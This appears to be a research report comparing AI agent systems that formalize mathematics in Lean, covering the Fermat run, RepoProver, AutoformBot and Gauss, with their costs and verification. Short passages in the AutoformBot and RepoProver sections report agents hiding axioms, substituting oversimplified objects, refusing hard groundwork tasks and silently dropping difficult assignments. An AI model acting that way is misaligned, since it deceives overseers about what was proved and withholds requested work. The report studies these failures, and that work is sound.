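A project of this size needs a plan that can change. If the 29,511 statements had been fixed in advance, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being false or too hard, the chance of proving all of them would be less than one in a trillion. On Prove2Me, an agent that gets stuck can post a different statement and a new sketch, and work on other branches stays valid.

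The end came suddenly because several large theorems still depended on the same few unproved results. Just before 10:01 pm Eastern time on 17 August, the platform accepted a proof of the last open statement. Within seconds, level lowering, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem changed to "proved".

### How the agents checked each other's statements

Agents in the Fermat run usually checked one another's new statements before any agent tried to prove them, because all work that relies on a false statement is wasted. Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early.

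On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a lemma about "model domination" that was false as written. A second agent found a counterexample before anyone had started proving it. The first agent wrote in an update that it had only argued that a certain case was fine, whereas the second agent had computed it.

A problem with another lemma came up about ninety minutes before the end. In simplified form, the lemma relied on the rule that two maps must be the same if they agree after multiplication by a number. This rule fails on a clock, where one o'clock and seven o'clock are different times but doubling either gives two o'clock. A reviewing agent had approved the lemma and reversed its decision only when another agent objected. The reviewer then rechecked the argument, found its mistake and decided to post a correction.

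These two cases suggest that a second agent can help, particularly if it checks in a different way, even though all these reviewers ran on the same kind of model and might make the same mistakes. They don't show how often reviewers missed an error, because the published excerpts are selected notable moments, most of them chosen by Claude. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in the excerpts.

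Missed errors of this kind could slow the project down but could not make the final theorem false, since Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma. Intermediate statements also did not need to match the literature exactly, because a lemma weaker than the published theorem still worked if it was strong enough for the next step. Only the final statement had to be faithful, and it is short enough for a person to read.

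### Checking the finished proof

Prove2Me had labelled the theorem "proved" after compiling each proof separately, against only the statements it imported, and had not yet checked the proof as a whole. In principle, a fault in the platform's records could have let two theorems each rely on the other. That evening, one agent told the project's readers that the theorem was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

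The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. According to the plan the agent had described, this included checking that each proof matched its card and used only the permitted axioms and the cards it declared, and that the dependency graph had no cycles. A day later, the team built everything as a single Lean project. That build fails if the project contains a `sorry` or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

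Anthropic then ran two outside tools on the released files. The first, comparator, comes from the Lean Focused Research Organization. It confirmed that the project proves exactly the theorem stated in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, which rules out any change to the theorem's meaning through a redefined symbol. It also reran the entire proof through Lean's kernel. The second tool, nanoda, is an independent version of the kernel written in a different language, Rust. It accepted every declaration, so a kernel bug could have let through a false proof only if nanoda had a matching bug. Anthropic patched nanoda to make it faster but left its logical rules unchanged.

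Asher shows that the statement requires a, b and c to be greater than 0 and n to be at least 3. This avoids the mistake in Buzzard's example, where the theorem as stated was false because Lean's natural numbers include 0.

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself, which took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib. He also looked for signs of cheating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People had recently found bugs in Lean that could let it accept a false proof, and a determined agent might exploit one. Buzzard asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it returned and found that they only defined a convenient tactic. These checks leave no serious doubt that the run succeeded.

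### What people contributed

Tianyi Peng, who started the project, works at Anthropic and leads the group at Columbia University that developed Prove2Me. Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities. It quotes two of Peng's instructions: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

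Such comments could have saved time by directing the agents to certain large parts first, but they contain no hint about how to prove anything. At least one human reviewer did comment on the mathematics, remarking that the agents had used a different argument of Mazur's from the one people usually cite for Frey curves. An agent looked into this and agreed, about five hours after the agents had finished that part of the proof.

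People contributed more before the run. They chose a theorem with a well-documented proof, recognized that the earlier attempts were failing, and replaced the harness. The agents did not have to work out how to organize a team of their size.

### The attempts that failed

Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts the agents had some initial success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run came after the switch to Prove2Me. Other developers, including Zhang and colleagues in their work on LeanMarathon, have seen the same pattern.

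The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, or roughly 700,000 lines. That is more than three times the length of the finished sphere-packing proof. The agents could evidently already write correct Lean in large quantities but couldn't fit it together, which supports Anthropic's explanation that the problem was coordination.

It also means that the eleven-day run started with existing code. Anthropic does not say which parts that code covered, and line counts are a poor guide to how much work it saved. A few thousand lines of well-chosen definitions could save more work than a much longer set of routine lemmas.

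Anthropic credits Prove2Me with three improvements. Agents could see from the dependency graph what to attempt next, even when they had forgotten earlier work. Separate files for statements and proofs made compilation faster. The descriptions let agents find and reuse results, which led to a simpler proof. The dependency graph directly addresses the fault Anthropic saw in the failed attempts, which makes it more plausible that the platform made the difference. Luck alone is a less convincing explanation because the earlier attempts broke down in a recognizable way and this one made steady progress for eleven days.

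Still, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the platform was the cause unless other things stayed the same. Anthropic's two accounts don't state whether the model, the budget or the prompts were the same, and they describe a second possible change. The successful run used what Anthropic calls a new harness, which combined Prove2Me with a multi-agent system based on Claude Code. The accounts therefore don't support The Next Web's description of the change as "Same agents, same weights", with the platform "as the only variable".

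Any of these differences could matter:

- **The model.** Anthropic used an internal research model, and companies update such models often. Even a modest improvement could have a large effect on a project with thousands of dependent parts.
- **The budget.** The six billion output tokens are the cost of the successful run. If the team stopped the earlier attempts after a small fraction of that, they were not a fair test of the old harness.
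- **The prompts.** By the last attempt, the team had seen how agents fail on this theorem and may have written better instructions.
- **The number of attempts.** Anthropic mentions "a number of" failures without giving the figure. A team that keeps trying until it succeeds will always have a record of failures followed by one success, whether or not its last change helped.

The cost is similarly uncertain. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web multiplied six billion tokens by the public price of Claude Fable 5.1, $50 per million output tokens, and got $300,000. The article presents this as an illustration, because a company pays less than list price to run its own model. The estimate also leaves out the failed attempts and the text the agents read. Agents that constantly search a library and reread files could read far more than they write.

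Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the model, budget and prompts really were the same. Then two cells of the two-by-two table are known: the new model failed with the old harness and succeeded with the new one. An older model would presumably have failed with the old harness too. The missing cell is an older model on Prove2Me. Let x be its chance of finishing the theorem there. The averaged split from the previous section then gives

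harness's share = ½ (x − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½ + ½x

and the model's share is ½ − ½x. If an older model had no chance, each gets half of the credit. If an older model would certainly have succeeded, the harness gets all of it. So even on this generous assumption, the run is compatible with anything from an equal split to a result that owes everything to the harness, at least among models recent enough to be worth trying.

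DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, goes further and calls the run evidence that agents' environments "matter as much as the models themselves". It has an obvious interest in this conclusion. An equal split of the credit would fit the claim, but would mean only that the project needed both a good enough model and a good enough harness. Anthropic has a commercial reason to credit its model but also gives Prove2Me much of the credit, which is perhaps better evidence that the platform mattered. However, Peng belongs to both organizations, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

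Much smaller projects provide some evidence about the missing cell. Publicly available models have completed papers and textbooks on Prove2Me, and agents on three personal Claude subscriptions used it to prove Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The platform therefore works with other models, but these projects don't show whether a weaker model could have kept going through 29,511 theorems, or written a 7,300-line proof when a step required it. I would guess that x is low for models from a year earlier and much higher for the public models of August 2026.

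Repeating the whole run with an older model would be expensive, but repeating a single branch might be enough. The case of Mazur's theorem took the agents only five days. A team could give that branch to an older model with Prove2Me and to the newer model without Prove2Me, using the same budget and starting files. Both models would need to have been trained before September 2026, because Anthropic has published the complete proof and any model trained since then may have learned from it.

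## Thousands of agents observed: whole textbooks formalized in Lean

A textbook has hundreds of results of similar importance instead of a single final theorem, and it usually proves most of them in full. In March 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta reported that about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 had formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. Two months later, largely the same group published a redesigned system. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked through 26 books, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6.

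These accounts are useful partly because they include failure counts. Gloeckle and colleagues recorded the outcome and token use of every agent run, whereas Anthropic published selected moments from the Fermat run.

### RepoProver

Gloeckle and colleagues first tried a simple design on a research preprint about matrices. One agent wrote all the definitions and theorem statements, started a separate prover for each theorem and inserted the finished proofs into the file. This worked for simple papers and single chapters, but a whole book was too much for the supervising agent's context window.

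Their next system, RepoProver, keeps the code in a repository managed by git, a program that stores every version of every file. Each agent works on its own copy and then files a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. Four kinds of agent do most of the work:

- **Sketchers** each read one part of the book, such as a chapter, and write its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.
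- **Provers** try to replace a `sorry` with a proof. If a statement is faulty or a lemma is missing, a prover can fix the problem itself or report it.
- **Reviewers** work in pairs. One compares the statements with the textbook and the other checks the quality of the code. Either can ask for changes, and a rejection from either one ends the pull request.
- **Maintainers** each take one reported problem and try to solve it, which can mean editing many files.

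The problem reports are short text files in a repository folder that serves as an issue tracker. Coding agents already know how to read and edit files, so the system needs no other way of passing messages. In one case, agents used the tracker to coordinate replacing a placeholder definition with the real one and repairing the proofs that depended on it. Smaller groups of agents close issues that others have resolved, look for duplicated code and compare progress with the list of targets.

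The book was Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics. The team chose it because its proofs are complete, Mathlib contains the mathematics they build on, and Mathlib lacks most of the book's own results. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy a proof from elsewhere during the run. A language model chose the important definitions and theorems as targets and left out lemmas used in only one proof.

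After a week the agents had formalized all 340 targets, in about 130,000 lines of code with 5,900 declarations. A declaration is any named item in Lean, such as a definition, theorem or small helper lemma. An outside audit, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, found no unnecessary axioms and five uses of `sorry` in the released code, all in exercises the agents had deliberately left unproved.

The agents' pull requests typically changed around 100 lines, and never more than a few hundred. RepoProver therefore never needed its model to write a proof nearly as long as the 7,300-line one in the Fermat run.

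### What became of 30,000 agent runs

| Outcome | Runs | Share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the main version | 3,490 | 17% |
| Approved but never merged | 589 | 1% |
| Reached the limit on review rounds or turns | 987 | 8% |
| Ended without a pull request | 14,192 | 14% |
| Ended because other work blocked the task | 4,668 | 10% |
| Aborted | 6,120 | 50% |

The runs in these rows add up to 30,046, although Gloeckle and colleagues print a total of 29,691. Only 12% of the runs led to merged work, but that figure understates the system's performance because it includes 13,602 runs by reviewers, which never file pull requests of their own. Most of the reviewer runs are presumably in the fourth row. Of the other 16,444 runs, 21% led to a merge, though some of those merges changed only the issue tracker and no Lean code.

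Aborted runs were the largest source of waste. Eight machines shared one network drive, which could not keep up when many agents copied the repository and compiled it at once. Tasks timed out, the team restarted the system several times, and agents often did not resume their work after a restart. A model that was better at mathematics would have lost those runs too, so this waste came from the harness.

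Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the total cost at about $100,000, or roughly $200 per page and $300 per target. They think this is no more than the salaries of a human team. Only $14,000 of it paid for the 561 million output tokens. Nearly all the rest paid for the 83 billion tokens the agents read.

Agents read so much because each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. If every turn adds m tokens, the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second, and so on. Over T turns it reads

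m(1 + 2 + … + T) = mT(T + 1)/2

The model rereads the conversation at each turn, and the average run had 54.8 turns, so it read about 1,530m tokens in a conversation only 55m tokens long. Providers reduce this cost by caching the processed text. They charge extra to store it, but only a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Caching would cut the input cost to about a fifth, from $416,000 to roughly $86,000. The team's logs did not record how much text came from the cache, so the $100,000 is an estimate based on this calculation.

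If the agents in the Fermat run read and wrote tokens in the same proportion, at the same relative prices, the total cost would be about $2 million, including the illustrative $300,000 for output tokens.

### How the agents got in each other's way

Agents also defined the Bender–Knuth involution twice, which caused more trouble than the data type they defined three times because both definitions were wrong. The involution is a rule for rewriting a grid of numbers. It can turn a grid with three 1s and five 2s into one with five 1s and three 2s, but certain matched entries must stay the same. The textbook takes five pages to define the rule and prove that it works. One agent's version ignored the matching and changed every entry it could, while the other followed the matching but changed the wrong 2s.

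Lean accepted both faulty definitions. Provers proved the lemmas that happened to be true under them. When a lemma was false, provers left comments and counterexamples but didn't work out how to repair the definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the harness made the model's original mistake harder to correct, because their prompts focused each agent on its own proof while reviewers resisted changes that would undo existing work.

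Other problems came from the way the harness created tasks:

- **Side projects.** The book mentions Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings without proving it. Once agents had stated such a result in Lean without marking it as cited, the harness treated the missing proof as work to be done. Agents began to develop the theory of Pfaffians, which are relatives of determinants, although none of the targets needed it.
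- **Merge conflicts.** Some agents whose changes kept going out of date in the merge queue gave up and filed an issue instead. Each new issue could start another maintainer, whose changes made the queue longer still.
- **Paperwork.** When the team required agents to document carefully what was blocking them, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", which explained why a distant problem prevented progress instead of solving anything. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more work.

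The team changed the system a handful of times during the week, rewriting prompts, adding types of agent and adjusting review rules. They also paused the run and had separate agents write a detailed report on every remaining target and its obstacles. After the team restarted the run with that report, a larger share of the agents succeeded. The people involved deliberately did not study the proofs, but they chose which of the agents' observations to pursue.

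Although the model stayed the same throughout, the improvement does not isolate the value of a better harness. The remaining tasks had also changed, and the fall in aborted runs came partly from repairs to faulty software.

### What AutoformBot changed

In AutoformBot, built by Rammal and colleagues, a long-running agent called the orchestrator reads the book and turns it into a task graph. Each task covers one statement or one repair and, as in other harnesses with a dependency graph, becomes ready once its dependencies are complete. RepoProver's software did not track dependencies, although its agents often recorded them in comments.

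The graph should also prevent many duplicate definitions, because two theorems that use the same definition can both depend on the one task that creates it. This works only within a book, since AutoformBot treats each book as a separate project. In slides also called *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), Rammal lists duplication between books as a remaining risk.

To relieve the merge bottleneck, AutoformBot compiles several waiting changes together. If the combined version fails, the software repeatedly halves the batch to find the faulty change, merges the good changes before it and rejects the faulty one. A batch of eight with one fault takes about four builds instead of eight, and a batch without faults takes one.

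The orchestrator's plans got worse as its conversation grew over dozens of planning rounds. It wrote vague tasks or silently stopped assigning difficult ones. Rammal and colleagues call this "LLM fatigue". They gave the orchestrator a to-do list on disk, so it could rely less on its conversation, and moved some of its work to agents with narrower jobs.

One of these is the trace analyzer. Each failed task gets its own analyzer, which reads the compiler errors, the reviewer's comments and the record of the worker's attempts. It then writes a guide for the next worker, listing the code that almost worked, the correct names of Mathlib lemmas and the strategies that failed. Without a guide, workers tended to retry the same failed proof, which Rammal and colleagues call a "frontal assault". A trace analyzer can run for a long time too, but its conversation concerns only one task.

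After each merge, the supervisor similarly finds the book's targets that the new code affects and has them graded again. If a target fails, another agent creates a separate repair task for each fault, such as each remaining `sorry`. RepoProver had agents that scanned for problems, but their instructions were so general that they missed deeper ones such as the faulty involutions.

Several workers can also work on the same task at once, and the system keeps the first acceptable result. Rammal and colleagues removed the trace analyzer, the supervisor and the orchestrator's replanning one at a time on one small book, and found that each removal lowered the completion rate.

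Some failures persisted despite these additions. Workers often refused tasks that needed a lot of groundwork, such as the theory of differential forms, because they judged them too difficult. Others hid axioms or replaced a difficult object with an oversimplified one, and stricter review led them to hide axioms more subtly.

### Twenty-six books, from 40% to 99%

The resulting library, ATLAS, has more than 45,000 declarations and about 484,000 lines of code. AutoformBot ran for about a week on each book. People gave no help on some books, and on others they sent a few messages of general advice a day, such as to split a difficult task into lemmas. The system formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%, as judged mainly by other language models.

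| Targets formalized | Books |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | Real Analysis (99%), Complex Variables (97%), Algebraic Combinatorics (95%), Introduction to Functional Analysis (94%) |
| 80–89% | Fourier Analysis (89%), High Dimensional Statistics (89%), Algebra Notes (86%), Theory of Probability (84%), An Algorithmist's Toolkit (83%), Introduction to PDEs (82%), Number Theory I (80%) |
| 70–79% | Arithmetic Geometry (79%), Differential Analysis (78%), Differential Geometry (76%), Theory of Computation (71%) |
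| 60–69% | Projection Theory (66%), Algebraic Topology I (64%), Combinatorial Optimization (61%), Algebraic Geometry I (60%), Tensor Categories (60%) |
| 50–59% | Buildings (59%), Elliptic Curves (59%), Geometry of Manifolds (56%), Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics (52%) |
| 40–49% | Boolean Functions (41%), Lie Groups (40%) |

Almost the same model and harness produced all of these results, so most of the variation must come from the books. Mathlib already covers much of basic real analysis, and the agents needed only 2,224 lines for the real analysis book. The book on Lie groups took 50,594 lines and about 180 times as much computing per completed target. The rates also depend on when the team stopped work on each book, which it did once each further success took a great deal of computing. More computing would therefore have raised at least some of the lower rates.

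It would be a mistake to conclude from RepoProver's 100% that it was the better system. Its team chose one book that suited Mathlib and counted only the important results, while AutoformBot's targets included every statement that its software identified as formalizable, across 26 books. The two systems never worked on the same book. (The Algebraic Combinatorics in the table is a 49-page set of notes by Richard Stanley.)

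Rammal and colleagues compared two models on Stanley's notes, with one worker per task and the same budget. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the 39 targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. They attribute the difference to the models' ability to write Lean, since everything else was identical. This is probably mostly right, although they used Claude for most of the project and their prompts may suit it better. The result also casts doubt on Gloeckle and colleagues' expectation that other frontier models would do about as well as Claude on their textbook. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) have since built a wider test of frontier models, described in *AutoformBench*.

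According to Rammal's slides, ATLAS's code helped solve a previously unsolved problem in Lean's official evaluation set. The library does not yet meet Mathlib's standards, and people will have to reconcile the conventions of different books before it can serve as an extension of Mathlib.

### Tokens per result

Despite its many agents and aborted runs, RepoProver used about half as many output tokens per result as the Fermat run, if one counts declarations for RepoProver and theorem cards for the Fermat run. RepoProver used 561 million output tokens for 5,900 declarations, or about 95,000 each. The Fermat run used about six billion for 29,511 theorem cards, or about 200,000 each. Counting results differently could change which run was more efficient.

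But a card is much larger than a typical declaration. Anthropic also counts about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside the proof files, and RepoProver's declarations include small lemmas of this kind. Including the supporting lemmas raises the Fermat total to about 562,500 results and lowers the average to about 11,000 tokens per result, which makes the Fermat run look almost nine times as efficient as RepoProver.

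| Unit | RepoProver | Fermat run |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, compared with theorem card | 95,000 | 200,000 |
| Declaration, compared with card or local lemma | 95,000 | 11,000 |
| Line of code | 4,300 | 460 |
| Line of code, without Fermat's generated boilerplate | 4,300 | 570 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because its units are of similar size. RepoProver's declarations average 22 lines, and Fermat's cards and local lemmas average 19 without boilerplate, while a card with all its local lemmas has about 350. Small lemmas are still an imperfect unit, because the Fermat code contains a lot of duplication and a lemma that several agents prove separately is counted several times. A system that wrote one general lemma instead would have a lower count, even though its work would be better.

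The token counts aren't quite comparable either. RepoProver's logs lack detailed figures for the first hours, when the sketchers did much of their work, so its true total is somewhat higher. The Fermat total leaves out the failed attempts, although the finished proof reuses some of their code. Output counts also exclude the tokens that agents read, which made up most of RepoProver's cost.

Much of the gap may reflect RepoProver's technical problems. Excluding aborted runs, it used about 48,000 tokens per declaration. The runs that led to merges used about 16,000 per declaration, not far above the Fermat figure, but the Fermat figure also includes reviewers and unsuccessful attempts. Still, the lower number suggests that writing the successful proofs took a small share of RepoProver's tokens.

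ATLAS has to be compared differently because Rammal and colleagues report its token use as a weighted total, counting each output token as five ordinary input tokens and each cached token as a tenth of one. RepoProver's figures imply a price of $5 per million input tokens. At that price, ATLAS would have cost about $920,000, or $320 per completed target and $20 per declaration, compared with about $290 and $17 for RepoProver.

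Gloeckle and colleagues predicted that a better harness could cut costs by a factor of three to ten without a better model. AutoformBot's costs show no such saving, even though it also had a newer model. The prediction may still be correct, because many of the 26 books were harder to formalize in Lean than Grinberg's, and AutoformBot checked its results more thoroughly. On Grinberg's book, AutoformBot might have been far cheaper.

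### The missing combinations

Both projects show that agent teams can formalize large parts of graduate mathematics with little human help. They also report realistic costs and record what goes wrong, which is more useful for improving a harness than a success rate alone. Gloeckle and colleagues go further and conclude that the bottleneck is now how the agents are organized, no longer the models' reasoning.

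Their own run gives this some support, since half its output tokens went to aborted agents. But a list of a harness's failures shows where it wasted effort, not what a weaker model would have achieved without those faults. The Gemini result suggests that the model still matters a great deal. Some failures also have no single cause, since a stronger model might have defined the Bender–Knuth involution correctly and a better harness might have caught the mistake.

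RepoProver used an older model, Opus 4.5, in a simpler harness, while AutoformBot used a newer one, Opus 4.6, in a more elaborate harness. The two-by-two table has no results for Opus 4.6 in RepoProver or Opus 4.5 in AutoformBot. The two results we have also come from different books. The Fermat run doesn't fill the gap, because its model, harness and task were all different.

Both harnesses are open source, so other groups could run all four combinations on one book. AutoformBot's full attempt at Stanley's notes would cost about $7,000 at the price above. If the others cost about the same, one run of each combination would cost less than $30,000 in total, but distinguishing a real difference from luck would take several runs of each.

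## Projects in which people supplied the plan: the prime number theorem and sphere packing

AutoformBot's orchestrator is an agent, so its plans were part of the system under test. In other projects people did some or all of the planning, which means the result could come from the human plan as well as from the model and the harness. Separating the effects of all three takes eight combinations instead of four, because each cell of the two-by-two table needs a run with the plan and one without.

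Planning covers several jobs. Someone has to split the proof into lemmas, state the definitions and lemmas in Lean, and find a way around a lemma that resists every attempt. People and agents divided these jobs differently in five projects:

| Project | Split the proof into lemmas | Wrote the Lean statements | Repaired dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, September 2025 | People | Gauss, with people checking the critical ones | People, often by adding lemmas |
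| Sphere packing in dimension 8, early 2026 | People | People wrote the key definitions, Gauss many smaller statements | Gauss |
| Sphere packing in dimension 24, early 2026 | Gauss, from a published paper | Gauss, building on the dimension 8 code | Gauss, as far as Math, Inc. has said |
| Bounded prime gaps, 2026 | Axiom's team | Axiom's page doesn't specify | Axiom's page doesn't specify |
| Tensor networks, July 2026 | Agents, from published papers | Agents, with people reviewing them | Agents, except where a statement was wrong |

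### The strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem states that there are roughly x/log x primes up to x, and its strong form adds a tight bound on the error. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set its formalization as a challenge in January 2024 (Lichtman and Han, *Gauss*, 2025). They also led a volunteer project, PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, in which software engineers with a few spare weekend hours took on single goals from a blueprint. Kontorovich recalls in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that the last goals took five eight-hour days at a workshop, and that he then added the final step.

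The start-up Math, Inc. then used its system Gauss to prove the strong form in three weeks. The proof has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote four of the main files, which run from basic complex analysis to a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. According to Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, three other files came from the volunteers' project. Math, Inc. changed a few statements in those files to fit the stronger bound and had Gauss repair the proofs.

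The repository credits "targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas and strategies". Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. explained what this meant in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025), a public chat thread. People wrote the blueprint, although a language model generated some of its informal proofs. Gauss worked mainly from the most basic lemmas upwards. When it couldn't prove one, it produced an analysis of the cause, which might be a faulty Lean statement, too large a step or a mistake in the blueprint. A mathematician then revised the blueprint, often by adding intermediate statements. One lemma about an antiderivative got its own dependency graph.

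This help probably mattered more than the amount of text suggests, because people stepped in on the lemmas where Gauss was stuck, and more retries might never have proved them. The resulting plan was very detailed. Adam Topaz, another participant in the thread, remarked that an ordinary written proof would leave most of its lemmas implicit. The run therefore shows that Gauss could turn a detailed plan into Lean, but it is little evidence of what Gauss could have done with a textbook proof.

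People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. In the thread, Jason Rute illustrated the danger with an invented lemma, `1/2 < 1`. Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers unless told otherwise and rounds the quotient down, so the lemma states that 0 < 1. Lean accepts the proof, but the lemma is useless in an argument about fractions. Poiroux replied that such mistakes had happened a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas and sometimes used them.

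According to Poiroux, Gauss's performance improved as the project went on, and the blueprint's steps are larger near the final theorem. It isn't clear whether the system had changed or the later steps were easier for it.

Gauss also had few concepts to define. Rute counted about 30 definitions in the code, all basic, and expected a project with many definitions, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, to be "a very different beast". He joked that Math, Inc.'s mathematician Jared Lichtman would also have to learn the proof. Eleven months later, the agents in the Fermat run managed without a mathematician in that role.

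### Sphere packing in dimension 8

The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of n-dimensional space that identical balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in eight dimensions has the balls centred on a lattice called E₈, where they fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

Her proof uses a bound by Cohn and Elkies. Take a smooth, rapidly decreasing function f that is not identically zero. Suppose that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least a distance 1 from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing can fill a larger share of the space than

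f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½)

In eight dimensions that ball has volume π⁴/6144, so a function with f(0)/f̂(0) = 16 gives exactly π⁴/384. Viazovska constructed such a "magic" function from modular forms.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize the proof in early 2024, and Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. The team spent the next two years partly on choices that the original proof did not require. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such choice, about the magic function, which is a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper the exact paths don't matter, but Mathlib could deform only rectangular ones, so the team defined the function with those. They also replaced the inequalities at the end of Viazovska's proof with a more algebraic argument by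 Seewoo Lee, a member of the team, because it seemed easier to formalize.

In autumn 2025 Math, Inc. told the team that Gauss had filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders. One was a version of an integral that had held the team up for months. The company then stopped sending results. The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project write that they thought the company had lost interest until 30 January 2026, when its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and told him that a new version of Gauss had finished dimension 8.

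The final run took five days. It expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a later clean-up reduced that to 60,000. Math, Inc. says the human team had expected the remaining work to take another six months with existing tools. Among other things, Gauss proved that the function's two main parts are their own Fourier transforms, up to a sign. The team had not yet formalized that argument, which needs a path that touches the real line, where the functions inside the integrals are undefined.

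In another public thread, Hariharan's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Poiroux described the human involvement. People asked Gauss to move the project to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files and correct a tactic, and Poiroux merged the result with the team's latest code. Unlike in the prime number theorem project, they gave no mathematical hints and did not adjust the blueprint.

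Gauss dealt with dead ends on its own, but it had much more to start from than a paper. Christopher Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, thought that people had written all the key definitions. When he asked a coding agent to list the new definitions, it found 161, mostly simple abbreviations such as a name for the right half of the complex plane.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, attributes Gauss's success to almost two years of creative work and planning by the human team. Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser and may favor that team, but Hariharan and colleagues, including their co-author Poiroux, agree that Gauss directly used the human code and blueprint. The generated code is so long that they are still investigating how closely it follows the intended route.

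People had planned the mathematics in detail in the blueprint, but Gauss's code was not the reusable library they wanted. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of results already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up.

### Dimension 24, from the paper

Soon after her first proof, Viazovska and four colleagues used similar techniques to show that the Leech lattice gives the densest packing in 24 dimensions. Nobody had written a blueprint for this proof. Poiroux told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". Gauss also searched the literature when it needed to and finished in two weeks.

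| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Detailed human blueprint | Published paper |
| Sphere-packing code at the start | About 20,000 lines | 60,000 to 70,000 lines |
| Time | 5 days | 2 weeks |
| Lines added, after clean-up | About 40,000 | 120,000 to 130,000 |
| Lines added per day | About 8,000 | About 9,000 |

(EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives more than 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, but Math, Inc. reports about 200,000 for both dimensions together.)

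Gauss wrote about as much finished code per day without a blueprint as with one. Several other things also differed between the two runs, so the similar rates don't establish that the blueprint had become unnecessary.

Most important, Gauss could reuse existing code. Poiroux's remark describes the instructions Gauss received, and Avigad points out that the 24-dimensional proof builds on the one in dimension 8. The human team had defined packings and their density for any number of dimensions, and the Cohn–Elkies bound also works in any dimension. Much of the theory of modular forms carries over too, as does the general strategy of building a magic function from parts that are their own Fourier transforms up to a sign. An agent that reads the finished dimension 8 project can also see how to organize a proof of this kind in Lean, so the human blueprint may have helped with both theorems.

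Gauss may also have changed between the two runs. Math, Inc. built a version that the maintainers call "significantly more powerful" before it finished dimension 8, and has not said whether it improved the system again before dimension 24. It has not published a token budget for either run, so the dimension 24 run may have had far more computing power per day.

Some evidence suggests that the result surprised the company itself. Han opened the meeting on 30 January by saying, "We need your help with the 24-dimensional case." He may have wanted help with checking rather than planning, but Gauss finished while the team was still reviewing dimension 8 and, Avigad reports, without further input from the team.

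It seems fair to conclude that Gauss didn't need a new blueprint for a second theorem whose proof resembles the first. This doesn't show whether it could have proved the dimension 8 theorem from Viazovska's 2016 paper alone. Math, Inc. could test this by running the same version of Gauss on dimension 8 three times with equal budgets: once with only the paper, once with the human definitions added, and once with the blueprint as well. This report later describes a controlled experiment that removes the blueprint from a smaller task.

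In November 2025 the maintainers and the organizers of a Lean meeting in Italy had designed a fairer test of several companies' systems. Each system would receive the same informal proofs for three parts of the project, the same code and the same time limit, and the organizers would run the systems themselves. The test would have compared the systems on the same human plan. Only one company was willing and able to give them access, so they postponed it.

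### What Math, Inc. has disclosed about Gauss

Math, Inc. calls Gauss an autoformalization agent, but its announcements of the two projects don't name the language model it uses. Poiroux said, when asked about training, that Math, Inc. had not trained Gauss on the volunteers' prime number theorem project. Other participants asked about rewards in training and the cost of the run, but got no answer in the thread. Rute thought that Gauss might simply be a large agent system built around existing models.

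After the sphere-packing run, Poiroux identified the exact version of the human code that Gauss had started from, but said he could not share the later history of changes. That history would help show which parts of the blueprint Gauss followed, where it got stuck and what it tried next.

Math, Inc. has released *Open Gauss*, which starts and tracks groups of agents working on a Lean project. According to its documentation, the proving behaviour comes from lean4-skills, a package by Cameron Freer, who also contributed to the sphere-packing project. Outsiders can study this harness, but its release doesn't establish that the same software produced the large proofs.

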